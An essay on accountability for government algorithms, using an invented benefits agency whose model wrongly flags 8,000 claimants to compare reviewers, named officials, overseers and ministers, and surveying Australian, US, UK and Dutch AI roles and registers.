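Better working methods might make the officer a suitable person to answer for the decision. In some experiments, people made better use of an algorithm's advice when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing it. This is hard to arrange when officers receive a file because the model flagged it. The invented agency could also give officers some unflagged claims, without telling them which claims were flagged. This would let it estimate how many overpayments the model misses, but it would take up more of the officers' time.

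Some officials doubt that government can afford human reviewers. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was speaking about IT and security, not benefit decisions, and would let AI agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had good risk management and had analysed its networks. At the same event Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people in the loop, and said that someone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. If Rojas is right about the money, responsibility moves to whoever decided to run the system without a reviewer.

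Choosing who should answer is hardest when the officers did their jobs well. They can explain why each of the 8,000 hypothetical claims was sound, but not why payment stopped before they had opened the files. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, describes an "oversight fallacy", in which people attach accountability to visible outcomes even though the real choices were made earlier, when the system was designed and authorised. He adds that many troubling results come from systems working exactly as intended.

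### A named senior official

The traditional alternative is to hold someone more senior answerable. In the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, which Schmitz and Bryson summarise, ideal civil servants carry out instructions as if they matched their own convictions. In return, they bear little or no blame for decisions that comply with the rules, and the blame passes to their superiors and ultimately to elected politicians. At the invented agency, one senior official would answer for the model. That official could change the threshold, hire more reviewers or keep payments running during a review, none of which an officer can do.

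Thompson objected in 1980 that this hierarchical answer distorts the idea of responsibility. A high position does not guarantee control over everything that happens below it. As Thompson later argued, it is unfair to penalise leaders for failures they could not have prevented.

But Thompson's work shows that leaders often have more control than they admit. He allows that an oil company executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the managers and workers on the rig, but if the executive neglected a duty, it can still be right to name that neglect as one of the most important causes. He is also sceptical of officials who say they had no choice. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who is caught in a storm and must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship, but still chooses between the two.

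The senior official at the invented agency may have had no money for a sixth reviewer but had other options, such as raising the threshold for flagging claims. If a higher threshold flagged only 4,000 claims, of which 1,400 were overpaid (these figures are also invented), the agency would miss 600 overpayments that it now finds. But it would wrongly flag 2,600 people instead of 8,000, and the same five officers would have two hours for each file instead of 48 minutes. The official is also making a decision by leaving the threshold where it is.

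Naming one person may also change how people behave before anything goes wrong. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a team that succeeds only if at least two members make an effort. Their boss sees whether the project succeeded but not who did what, and she is unwilling to punish anyone who was not responsible for a failure. If she makes the whole team responsible and it fails, she cannot tell who should have stepped forward, so she punishes nobody. The members foresee this, and none makes an effort. Naming one member solves the problem by giving that member a reason to get the others to help. This works only if the boss cannot punish anyone else, since otherwise the formal declaration would be empty talk.

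This is a proof about an idealised team, and Li and Schnedler did not test it on officials. It assumes that colleagues who refuse a request from the person in charge face some penalty, such as pressure from their peers. A named official whom other departments can ignore without penalty is in a much weaker position. Thompson gives the example of the national intelligence director, a post that an official commission proposed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The director was meant to have personal responsibility for coordination, but the post never received the budget and staffing powers it needed. The model also implies that where results depend partly on luck, the boss must accept that she will sometimes blame someone who did nothing wrong.

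Government would have to narrow the immunity for everyone except the named official before adopting it. In its current form, it would have protected the two Australian public servants who misled people during Robodebt, as long as someone else was the named official. A workable version would protect colleagues from blame for the overall result, but not from blame for lying or neglecting their own tasks.

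In the hard case, the named official can explain the threshold and the decision to stop payments before review. It is less clear whether the official deserves blame, since there may be nothing to punish if both choices followed the procedure and the official inherited them. No official can personally compensate the 8,000 households in this invented case for their losses.

### The agency as a body

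The agency can compensate for those losses, and some philosophers think it can also bear responsibility in a fuller sense. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that certain groups are agents in their own right. In their view, a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. The hypothetical agency seems to qualify, because it has the data to see how its threshold affects people and the power to change that threshold.

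Pettit uses a voting puzzle to show how a group's decision can differ from the views of its members. Suppose a panel of three at the invented agency will suspend payments only if the model is accurate enough, the overpayments are large enough and the hardship is small enough. Each member thinks a different condition is unmet, so all three oppose suspension. But each condition has two votes in its favour, so if the panel votes on the conditions one at a time, it will suspend payments against the wishes of every member.

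Pettit concludes that no individual can then be held responsible. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call any such outcome a "responsibility void". In their simpler example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and each friend goes to a different one. Neither is responsible for the failed meeting, because neither had a choice that made it less likely. If such voids occur in government, either the body as a whole answers for them or nobody does.

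One objection is that taxpayers pay while nobody changes their conduct. The Dutch fine and the Michigan settlement were both paid with public money, not by the officials whose decisions led to them. A penalty taken from an agency's own budget might get more attention from its managers, but it could also hurt the public. If a fine cost the invented agency one of its five review officers, the other four would have about 38 minutes for each flag.

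Blaming the whole body can also be unfair to members who did nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes the long-running dispute over this.

Schmitz and Bryson raise a deeper objection about "ethics sinks", structures in which responsibility disappears because people treat something as a moral agent when it is not one. They mainly reject the idea that an AI system could be responsible for its own actions. Holding someone responsible, they argue, works only if reward and punishment have a lasting effect on them. People have a permanent aversion to losing their liberty, income or standing. An AI system may respond to incentives, but its operators can remove that response or delete the memory behind it. Blaming the system therefore only hides the fact that nobody is answering for what it did. They conclude that all responsibility for what a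 bureaucracy does must trace back to people who have both discretion and something to lose.

Schmitz and Bryson also say that a bureaucracy's rules, hierarchy and records have no moral agency of their own, and only extend what its human members can do. If that is right, it also counts against List and Pettit, because managers, not the agency, feel any fear that a fine causes. But Schmitz and Bryson are not entirely strict about this, since at one point they accept oversight structures that keep accountability with humans "or at least" with legal entities, and a public agency can be a legal entity.

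Whether organisations are moral agents matters little in the hard case. The duty to repair harm does not depend on anyone's fault, and Thompson points out that compensation works just as well if organisations are not moral agents. The hypothetical agency can owe 8,000 households their missing payments without anyone proving that it has a mind. But Schmitz and Bryson are right about how the problem gets fixed, because the agency will stop suspending payments too early only when a particular person changes the manual.

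### The people who design and oversee the structure

When everyone has followed the procedure and the result is still bad, the procedure itself is probably at fault. Thompson's idea of responsibility for an organisation's design applies to such cases. In his view, officials who have the knowledge and power to correct a harmful structure but do not can be responsible for the harm that follows, even when it is very large.

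Looking for past designers soon brings back the problem of many hands because, as Thompson says, an organisation's design usually comes from many decisions over a long time. The people who knew about a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it. Thompson proposes that an investigation should separate individual errors from faults in the structure. The government should then appoint particular people to oversee the structure and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, it will be clear whom to blame for the next failure, even if many other people contributed to it. Thompson admits that, ironically, this adds more hands, but he thinks it helps because the overseers' duties are more precise.

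Investigators have to say who did what, even if they punish nobody. Thompson criticises the commission on the 2001 attacks for declining to judge individuals. The commission wrote, for instance, that "information was not shared", which does not tell a reformer whose job to change. A finding that the invented agency "lacked a culture of monitoring" would be useless to anyone rewriting its manual. A more helpful finding would be that the data team compared flags with review results every month and had nobody to send the comparison to.

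Overseers need independence and knowledge, and Thompson recognises that these conflict. People learn how an organisation works by spending years inside it and making friends there, but this also makes them less willing to challenge it. Overseers' duties can also conflict. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, one US agency was responsible for both encouraging offshore drilling and regulating its safety. The government later split it into three. For the same reason, an official at the invented agency who has a target for recovering overpayments should not be the person who judges whether the model flags too many people.

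The standard objection to appointing overseers is that each overseer will need another, without end. Thompson's reply is to avoid a hierarchy of bodies that all do the same work. Overseers can work alongside each other with different functions, under rules on consultation and on who prevails if they disagree. Where one body must stand above another, it should have a different task.

He illustrates this with credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to risky bonds before the financial crisis that began in 2007. The banks that sold the bonds chose and paid the agencies. The US Senate adopted a proposal for an independent board that would choose which agency rated each new bond of a certain type, based on competence and past performance. The board would not have checked the ratings itself. Congress dropped the idea from the final law, so the design remains plausible but untested.

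Schmitz and Bryson would instead end the chain of responsibility with people who answer to the public, which in a democracy means elected representatives. They consider responsibility legitimate only if it leads back to such people. This stops the regress in theory, but a minister who never asks about the invented agency's model provides no oversight of it.

Elected politicians also have their own decisions to answer for. Santoro distinguishes administrative errors, such as bad calibration or weak monitoring, from political ones, such as failing to decide how much fairness to give up for efficiency. The 8,000 wrong flags in the invented example could be either. If nobody had noticed that four in five flags were wrong, the error would be administrative, and the overseer should explain it. If the agency knew and judged the wrong flags acceptable in order to find 2,000 overpayments, a minister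 should defend that choice in public.

Green's alternative to relying on frontline reviewers also puts the burden on the people who adopt a system. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its choice in writing, with evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them, and win approval in a public review. Green thinks an agency should not use an algorithm that is unfit for the decision, even with a human reviewer.

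Designers and overseers are best placed to explain the hard case, because the fault lies in the procedure. But an overseer appointed afterwards cannot answer for a year before the post existed, and an overseer's recommendations do not give a household money for rent in the meantime.

### Dividing the answer

Since none of these candidates can answer for everything, the better course is to divide the answer by subject and give each part to whoever controls it. For the invented hard case the division could look like this:

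| Who answers | For what | What they would have to explain or do |
|---|---|---|
| Review officer | The decision on each file, given the time and information available | Why this claim was sound |
| Named senior official | The threshold, the number of reviewers and what happens after a flag | Why payment stopped before anyone had looked |
| Overseer | Whether the procedure works as a whole | What the comparison of flags with review results showed, and what should change |
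| Minister | How much error is acceptable | Whether 8,000 wrong flags are a fair price for finding 2,000 overpayments |
| The agency | Explanation and repair for every claimant | Pay what it owes and correct the record, whoever was at fault |

The main gain is that people answer for things they can change, so an officer is less likely to be blamed for a threshold someone else set. Claimants also get their money without waiting for an inquiry to decide who was at fault.

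Some division of this kind may be unavoidable. Braham and van Hees prove that when no single person can dictate the outcome, a decision procedure can rule out responsibility voids only if it allows different people to be responsible for different features of the outcome, which they call fragmentation. In their example, a university committee ties between three candidates and the chair breaks the tie in favor of Ben, who works on social choice theory. A member who voted for Alice, who also works on social choice theory, is partly responsible for the choice of field but not for the choice of a man. The proof assumes that everyone knows the relevant facts and always has a reasonable alternative. Officials often have neither, so an agency can divide responsibility carefully and still have outcomes for which no one is responsible.

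Dividing responsibility among several officials can leave the person affected without a full answer. If a claimant asks why her payment stopped, the officer could say that it happened before the file arrived, the senior official that the error rate was within the minister's limit, and the minister that operational matters are for the agency. Each answer might be true, but she would still face the problem of many hands. One office therefore has to give her the whole answer in the agency's name, and everyone else has to give that office their part of it by a deadline.

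It can also be unclear who is responsible when two people's duties overlap. Li and Schnedler's model suggests that if the overseer and the senior official share responsibility for watching the error rate, each may leave it to the other. It would be safer for their job descriptions to assign each task to one person. The overseer would report the rate, and the senior official would act on it or refuse in writing.

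The arrangement could also become an excuse. Green describes how Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered criticism by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency could similarly run a poor system and point to its overseer whenever anyone complained. If a model had been wrong about 8,000 invented claimants and its overseer had never made the agency change anything, outsiders would have good reason to be suspicious.

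## Writing the roles into the organisation

After an agency decides who should answer for what, it still has to create posts with matching powers. Making a senior official answerable for the invented agency's threshold achieves little if a different division sets it. Australia and the United States have created roles specifically for AI. In the United Kingdom, two older roles, created to oversee public money and major projects, also cover AI.

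### Australia

The second version of Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect in December 2025. The Digital Transformation Agency's standard for accountability sets out the roles and was still current in March 2026.

Each agency must have an accountable official who answers for carrying out the whole policy. This official is the agency's contact for the rest of government and must notify the Digital Transformation Agency when the agency decides to deploy a high-risk use case. This notice gives the Digital Transformation Agency an overall view of high-risk uses and a chance to help reduce the risks, but it is not a request for permission. An agency can give the role to one person or the chair of a committee, or share it among several executives.

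Every use case within the policy's scope also needs an accountable use case owner. The owner registers the use case with the accountable official, assesses its likely impact, monitors it and repeats the assessment when necessary. Owners can delegate these tasks to other suitable staff.

The owner's duties include monitoring, so someone should still be answerable for a model in its fifth year. Accountable officials should have enough authority and influence to put the policy into practice, but the standard gives neither them nor the owners an express right to stop a system. It also doesn't specify who accepts the risk that remains after an assessment. An agency that copied the standard word for word would have to settle both points itself.

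### The United States

Russell Vought, the director of OMB, set out the American rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21. It replaced a memorandum from the previous administration and applies to all executive agencies, including independent regulators, but not to AI in national security systems. Its main aim is faster adoption, and Vought tells agencies to "cut down on bureaucratic bottlenecks".

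Every agency must have a chief AI officer, who can be an existing official, such as the chief information officer, but must have significant expertise in AI. In about two dozen large agencies, the officer must also be a senior executive or equivalent. Those agencies also need an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary (a department's second-in-command) or equivalent, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. The board includes members from the legal, budget, privacy and civil rights offices, so a lawyer who thinks a system is unlawful can raise the objection with someone senior enough to act on it.

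For each high-impact system, a named person has to accept the risk by signing the impact assessment. Before that person signs, a reviewer from the same agency who had no part in developing the system looks for gaps, and the signer must receive any comments. The signer can disregard them, but after a failure, investigators could see who approved the system and which warnings that person had. A rule like this would at least have made it harder to leave the legal problem out of the Robodebt submission.

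A signature records a decision on one day, but agencies must keep monitoring high-impact AI afterwards. Vought does not require the signer to do that monitoring, or require anyone to own the system for its whole life. An agency could combine the two designs by giving the system a permanent owner, as Australia does, and having that owner sign or at least ask for the signature.

### The "super intelligence" order

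On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change of term as the order's purpose. The order did not repeal M-25-21. Earlier government documents stay as they are unless someone later changes them, as the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*. Dickey (2026) also describes the immediate change as linguistic in *AI by any other name?*. Chief AI officers therefore kept their duties, and agencies still had to convene their boards.

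Replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" could make the people in these roles harder to find. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* that the department extended the new wording to official titles. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that other agencies were still writing "AI" in December. Someone who wants to complain to an agency's chief AI officer may have to search for two versions of the title.

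The order defines "super intelligence" by reference to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, while M-25-21 takes its definition of AI from a defence authorisation act. If OMB reissues the memorandum with the new term, it will have to say which definition determines whether a system needs a signature. The wording may change again, because the president's science adviser had 60 days from the order to propose a definition for Congress to enact.

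### The United Kingdom

A British accounting officer is usually the permanent secretary, the most senior civil servant in a department. The officer answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. The Treasury sets four tests for this spending: it must have legal authority, meet the standards expected of public bodies, give value for money and be feasible. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee questions accounting officers in public, usually drawing on a report from the National Audit Office.

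The role gets much of its force from a procedure for disagreement. If a minister wants something that fails one of the tests, the accounting officer must ask for a written direction. If the minister gives one, the officer carries it out, but the auditors receive the letters and everyone can see whose decision it was. In 2015 the head of the Cabinet Office asked for a direction before paying £3 million to Kids Company, a charity in financial trouble. Ministers gave it, and the charity closed within weeks. The procedure did not save the money, but it made clear that ministers had chosen to risk it.

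Had such a procedure applied to Robodebt, an official who knew about the 2014 legal advice would have had to stop the scheme or demand a written order. But this duty is of little use if nobody shows the official the advice.

Below the accounting officer, a senior responsible owner answers for one major project or programme. British civil servants normally give evidence to Parliament on behalf of their ministers, but since 2014 the owners of the government's largest projects have had to account for their own decisions. This helps while a system is being bought and installed, but less afterwards, because a benefits model may run for years after the project team has broken up.

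In 2013, a Treasury review led by Nicholas Macpherson suggested a way to close that gap. The Department for Transport had cancelled a rail franchise competition the year before, after finding errors in how it had calculated the financial security that bidders had to offer. Macpherson recommended that each business-critical model have a single senior responsible owner throughout its life. He also wanted accounting officers to confirm every year that their departments had a proper way of checking such models. He was thinking of spreadsheets and forecasts, but his recommendations would work just as well for a model that flags benefit claims.

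### One owner or several

Macpherson's single owner conflicts with Australian practice. The Digital Transformation Agency lets agencies split ownership, and recommends that they involve their technology staff and consider sharing accountability with them. This is sensible because few people understand both benefits law and machine learning, and an owner who knows only one will miss problems in the other.

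But shared ownership leaves gaps that neither owner notices. Suppose an employer's payroll software starts sending the invented agency monthly wages in a field meant for weekly wages. The model then flags many workers because their recorded wages are four times what they earn. The technology owner sees that the data arrived on time, and the payments owner sees a steady supply of flags. Each could reasonably assume that the other is checking whether the flags are right. Li and Schnedler's model of a team predicts much the same thing.

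A single owner with a named technical adviser would be better. The adviser would have to report problems in writing and the owner would have to reply, so the agency would draw on what both people know while only the owner remained answerable.

A system with one owner can still have its work divided among several people. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability*, a page of guidance from its pilot assurance framework, asks agencies to name the people responsible for using the system's outputs (including making decisions based on them), monitoring the system for errors, bias and unintended effects, and governing the data used to train, test and run it. Where feasible, the same person should not be responsible for all three.

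Taken literally, this would let the invented agency's head of payments both use the flags and monitor them, as long as someone else governed the data. Those are the worst two roles to combine, because the head of payments may have a target for recovering overpayments. The person who governs the data has less at stake and, in a small agency, could reasonably do the monitoring too.

Newer Australian guidance, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability* page for its impact assessment tool, focuses on the person making the decision. Agencies should consider whether that person can override the AI, what they need to know about its limits, and how they will record their reasoning. These measures help with a single claim, but a review officer who has overridden the model 800 times still can't change its threshold, so the owner needs to hear about the overrides.

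### Business side or technology side

Vought encourages agencies to give the job of accepting risk to officials who are accountable for the use case's mission outcome. At the invented agency, the single owner would therefore be someone who runs benefit payments rather than computers.

The main argument for this is that much of the harm happens after the model has produced its output. A technology director might get the supplier to improve the model, but does not have the head of payments' power to keep paying people while officers review their claims. In the invented example, that change to the manual would help the 8,000 people wrongly flagged more than any likely gain in accuracy.

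Technology staff are more likely than business managers to notice that a supplier's update has shifted the scores, and they may be the only people who know how to disconnect the model without breaking the payment system. A head of payments may also sign a technical assessment without understanding it. Business-side ownership therefore works only if the technical adviser's opinion, including any doubts, is attached to whatever the owner signs.

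Responsibility for general-purpose tools should instead be split between two roles. Nobody in a police intelligence unit can answer for how Copilot works across a whole force, so a technology director should own the tool and decide who may have it. The head of each unit should answer for what the unit does with it. West Midlands Police would have benefited from having both roles.

### How high the signature should go

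Agency heads in the United States must enable trained and accountable officials to accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level". One reason is that senior officials have limited time. If a large agency had 200 AI use cases, its deputy secretary would need 600 hours, or about fifteen working weeks, to spend three hours on each. In practice, the deputy secretary would sign most of them unread. An official closer to the work would also know about practical problems, such as review officers already being a month behind.

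Officials close to the work also have targets to meet, and may have no power over the things that make a system dangerous. Suppose reviews at the invented agency take three weeks and payments stop in the meantime. The 8,000 households in the example would together miss 24,000 weeks of benefit before officers cleared them. At 200 dollars a week, the agency would be withholding 4.8 million dollars from people entitled to it. A middle manager who could not sign a contract for that much should not be able to accept this risk alone.

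Much depends on how "appropriate" is read, and Vought does not define it. One workable reading is the lowest-ranking official who controls every practical means of reducing the risk. At the invented agency, those means are the threshold, the number of review officers and the rule about payments. If three managers control one each, the person all three report to should sign. That official can still approve a risky system, but cannot claim that a safer option was outside their control.

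The American rules do leave some decisions to a senior official, the chief AI officer. Only the officer can waive a required safeguard, and the officer cannot delegate this power. The officer must also certify any pilot that is to run without the usual safeguards. An official who thinks that a system on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses does not meet the definition of high-impact must tell the officer in writing, and the officer can overrule them. This is sensible because the people running a programme are the most likely to think that the rules do not apply to it.

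The British arrangement shows that senior officials can remain accountable when more junior staff sign off decisions. An accounting officer can delegate thousands of spending decisions but still has to answer to Parliament for whether the system of delegation works.

### Promoting AI and policing it

M-25-21 gives each agency's chief AI officer two jobs that may conflict. The officer has to "champion" the agency's AI goals and promote adoption, but also oversees compliance with the risk rules, sets up the independent review of high-impact systems and decides on waivers. Australia's accountable officials face a milder version of this conflict, since the Digital Transformation Agency suggests they build a culture that "fairly balances AI risk management and innovation".

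Combining the jobs has some advantages. A person who promotes AI hears about projects early, when they are easy to change. Staff have more reason to hide a project from an officer whose only power is to refuse it. A small agency may have only one person who understands the technology well enough to do either job.

But this is close to the arrangement that the US government abandoned for offshore drilling after Deepwater Horizon. An officer who has spent a year persuading the invented agency's payments division to adopt a model will be reluctant to report that four in five of its flags are wrong. It is also easier to show success in promoting adoption than in preventing harm, because an agency can count the systems it has adopted but can't see the harm it avoided by turning one down.

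The independent reviewer reduces the conflict but does not remove it, because the reviewer works in the same agency, follows a process that the chief AI officer set up and cannot block anything. It would be better for the chief AI officer to promote AI and help projects meet the rules, and for someone whose performance rating does not depend on adoption, perhaps the head of legal or risk, to monitor the systems and decide on exceptions. American agencies could only partly divide the roles this way, because the power to waive safeguards has to stay with the chief AI officer. But the officer must already coordinate with other relevant officials before granting a waiver, so an agency could require the head of legal to countersign each one.

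### Recognising a title without powers

An agency can appoint all these people and still have nobody in charge. The US Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to small firms and guarantees their loans, is a recent example. Its inspector general, an independent watchdog within the agency, published an advisory on 28 September 2026, the day before the "super intelligence" order. Bracken (2026) described the advisory in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*.

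Almost fifteen months after M-25-21's deadline of early July 2025, the SBA had not convened its AI governance board or finished the board's charter. The agency also lacked a final AI strategy, a policy on generative AI and a process for identifying high-impact uses.

It had nevertheless begun to use AI for a purpose that OMB presumes to be high-impact. In January 2026 the SBA signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir, a data analysis company, for a fraud prevention pilot, and in July it expanded the work. According to SBA (2026), the tools would help the agency flag anomalies and find possible signs of coordinated fraud in pandemic relief programmes. The pilot was missing from the agency's inventory of AI uses. The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but SBA managers said it was not, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

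The managers may have had an argument, since a flag that only leads an investigator to open a file might not count as a principal basis for a decision. The invented agency could say the same about a model that only chose files for desk checks. But the SBA had no working process for settling the question. An official should have had to put the argument in writing to a chief AI officer with the power to reject it. Instead, the disagreement came out when an inspector general asked. Calling the work a pilot would not by itself have exempted it from the usual safeguards, because a pilot is exempt only if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it.

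Earlier warnings had not been enough. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the SBA had published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024. The SBA published its first in March 2026, listing seven use cases that officials described as far from full implementation. SBA managers told the inspector general that they had spent the past year improving computer systems and networks, a reasonable priority given the age of those systems. They agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations. Bracken does not report that the Palantir tools harmed any borrower, so the case is evidence only of missing controls.

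The SBA's gaps were easy to see because the board had not met. A board that meets every month can be just as ineffective. The quickest test is to ask for the last proposal it refused or sent back, and what happened next. If there has never been one, either every proposal was good or the board approves whatever it receives. It also helps to ask when officials receive the papers, because a chief AI officer who first sees a system after the agency has signed the contract can do little about it.

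Another sign is what happens to colleagues who ignore the person in the post. The weakness Thompson saw in the post of US national intelligence director can occur at any level. If the invented agency's head of monitoring asks for last month's review results and the payments division can refuse to send them, the agency has no effective monitoring, even if the post appears on its organisation chart.

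### Roles for the invented agency

The invented agency could fill most of the posts below with people it already employs. It reports to a minister, and its chief executive answers to parliament as a British accounting officer does.

| Post | Decides or checks | Power to stop the model | Explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | Decides how many wrong flags are acceptable | Can order a stop, or order the agency to continue, in writing | The limit, to parliament |
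| Chief executive | Accepts the risk of any use that can interrupt payments | Can stop any use, and alone can approve a restart | The agency's conduct as a whole, to parliament and auditors |
| Head of payments (use case owner) | Decides the threshold, the number of review officers and what happens after a flag; accepts the risk of desk checks | Must stop the model if errors pass the limit | Why the agency set up the process as it did |
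| Head of digital (accountable official) | Checks that every use case has an owner and follows the AI rules | Can block a new use that has no owner or assessment | How the agency applies its AI rules |
| Technical adviser | Checks supplier updates and the data going into the model | Can cut off faulty data | How the model produces its scores |
| Head of monitoring (overseer) | Checks flags against review results every month | Can pause the model if the head of payments has not acted within two working days | What the comparison showed |
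| Review officer | Decides each claim | Can restore payment on that claim | The reasons for that decision |
| Claimant response office | Collects answers from all the others | None | The whole answer, to the claimant |

The head of monitoring should report to the chief executive, because reporting to the head of payments would defeat the purpose of the post. The power to pause is deliberately a backup, so that neither head waits for the other to act.

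Suppose the model flags about 830 claims a month, of which about 170 are normally overpaid, in line with the invented yearly figures. One month, only 80 of the flagged claims are overpaid. The head of monitoring tells the head of payments, who has two working days to stop the model or explain in writing why it should continue. If the head of payments does neither, the head of monitoring pauses the model and payments carry on as normal. The technical adviser then traces the problem to payroll software that was reporting monthly wages as weekly ones. The chief executive decides whether to restart the model, and the claimant response office writes to everyone flagged that month without waiting for complaints.

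The two-day limit means that if the fall to 80 was only bad luck, the agency will have paused a useful model and missed some overpayments. The chief executive should accept a few false alarms of this kind, since a head of monitoring who gets into trouble for the first one is unlikely to raise the alarm again.

An agency too small for eight posts can combine some of them. The technical adviser could also be the head of digital, and in a very small agency the chief executive might run payments. Someone outside the payments chain should still do the monitoring, even if the agency has to borrow that person from another public body for a few days a month.

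## Keeping a register and usable records

New people will take over the posts in the invented agency's table. A new head of payments will know only what earlier holders wrote down and what colleagues remember, and those colleagues may have left by the time an investigator arrives. The new head and the investigator must first learn that a system exists, which they can do from the register, an agency's list of its AI use cases with the owner and status of each.

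### What goes in a register

In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency sets the minimum fields that an agency must fill in for every use case within the policy's scope:

- name, reference number, and a description covering what the AI does, its business objective and any underlying product;
- type of technology, such as generative AI or machine learning;
- domain and usage pattern, two standard categories for the area of work and the way the agency uses the AI;
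- lifecycle stage (discover, operate or retire);
- how far the agency has applied the government's technical standard for AI;
- the owner's name and email address;
- the criteria that brought the use case within the policy;
- inherent and residual risk ratings, meaning the risk before and after safeguards;
- the date of the last update to the impact assessment.

For a high-risk use case, the agency must add the dates of the last review and the next one. It must also send a copy of the register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months.

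A successor can learn from these fields what a system is for, whom to call and how old the impact assessment is, but not which version of the model is running, how often it is wrong or who can stop it. The fields may not even show who owned the system last year, because when the invented agency's head of payments retires, someone will probably type the new name over the old one. The six-monthly copies happen to form a rough history, but they could miss an owner who lasted four months. It would be safer to add a dated line for each change and keep the old one.

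This register is for officials. The Australian public gets a separate transparency statement from each agency. A year after these statements became mandatory, many were hard to find or contained little information, according to *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) from ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making.

### Public registers in three other countries

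The United States publishes most of its inventory of federal AI uses. For 2025 it listed 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Of these, 445 were high-impact (Caputo, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, 2026). About half the entries do not describe a tool in use, since 1,818 had reached deployment or a pilot (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026).

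The growth is hard to interpret. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the inventories at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that it probably reflected better reporting as well as more use, plus an unusually large jump at NASA. The total also leaves out some uses. The FBI's senior AI official put its approved use cases at 139, more than double the number in its public inventory, according to FedScoop's *AI use case inventory*. Some of that gap may be due to timing, since the inventory is annual. OMB also has agencies report certain widely used commercial tools in consolidated form, so if an American officer searched with Copilot, as the West Midlands officer did, the inventory might show only the product's name.

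The United Kingdom uses the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form on which public bodies explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. It became mandatory across central government in 2024, and 59 records had been published by May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The total had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI site. An undated count in Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* gives 136 records from 73 public bodies.

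The British government met its target of publishing a record by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March that year. The target excluded the public bodies attached to departments and any tool identified later. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets departments withhold information that might prejudice law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or help people game a process. Because of these limits, and because many American entries are for plans, the totals of 3,611 American entries and 125 British records don't show which government uses more AI.

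The Dutch algorithm register, which opened in December 2022, covers algorithms that don't learn from data as well as those that do, so a person harmed by a hand-written rule can look it up too. Its weakness has been that publication is voluntary, and agencies that expect criticism have the most reason not to publish. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only 5 percent of the 433 AI systems that government bodies had reported to it were in the register, though the register has grown since.

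### Complete entries and missing results

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has spent several years trying to get American agencies to fill in their AI inventories properly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the entries of 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of them. Some had left out the lifecycle stage, and two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI. GAO told the Department of Homeland Security, among others, to improve its inventory. The department offered its 2023 inventory in response, but GAO still found gaps.

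In February 2026 GAO found that the department's latest inventory, from January, did contain the required information. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) compares that finding with what a reader can learn from the entry for Mobile Fortify in a later update to the same inventory. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use this app to send facial images, fingerprints and photographs of identity documents to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection, another part of the department.

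Asked on the form whether it monitors the app for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." It gave no monitoring results or performance rate, and stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. The public can't tell from this whether the app misidentifies one person in ten or one in ten thousand. GAO had checked only whether the required information was present, so its finding is no evidence either way.

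Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, accuse DHS and ICE of falling short of even the Trump administration's minimal standards. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, in FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*, makes a similar complaint about the Justice Department's inventory, saying it is extremely difficult to tell how good the tools are or who is auditing them.

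Filling in the fields was still worth the effort. Because the department listed the Mobile Fortify app, people can argue about its missing error rate. An overall error rate would rarely show people how to defeat a system, though there may be a case for keeping secret some test results that would. Every entry for a system in use should give the number of cases it handled, how often it was wrong, who measured this and when. For the invented agency, the entry would read "10,000 claims flagged, 2,000 overpaid, 8,000 not", and a claimant would learn more from those figures than from all the Australian fields together.

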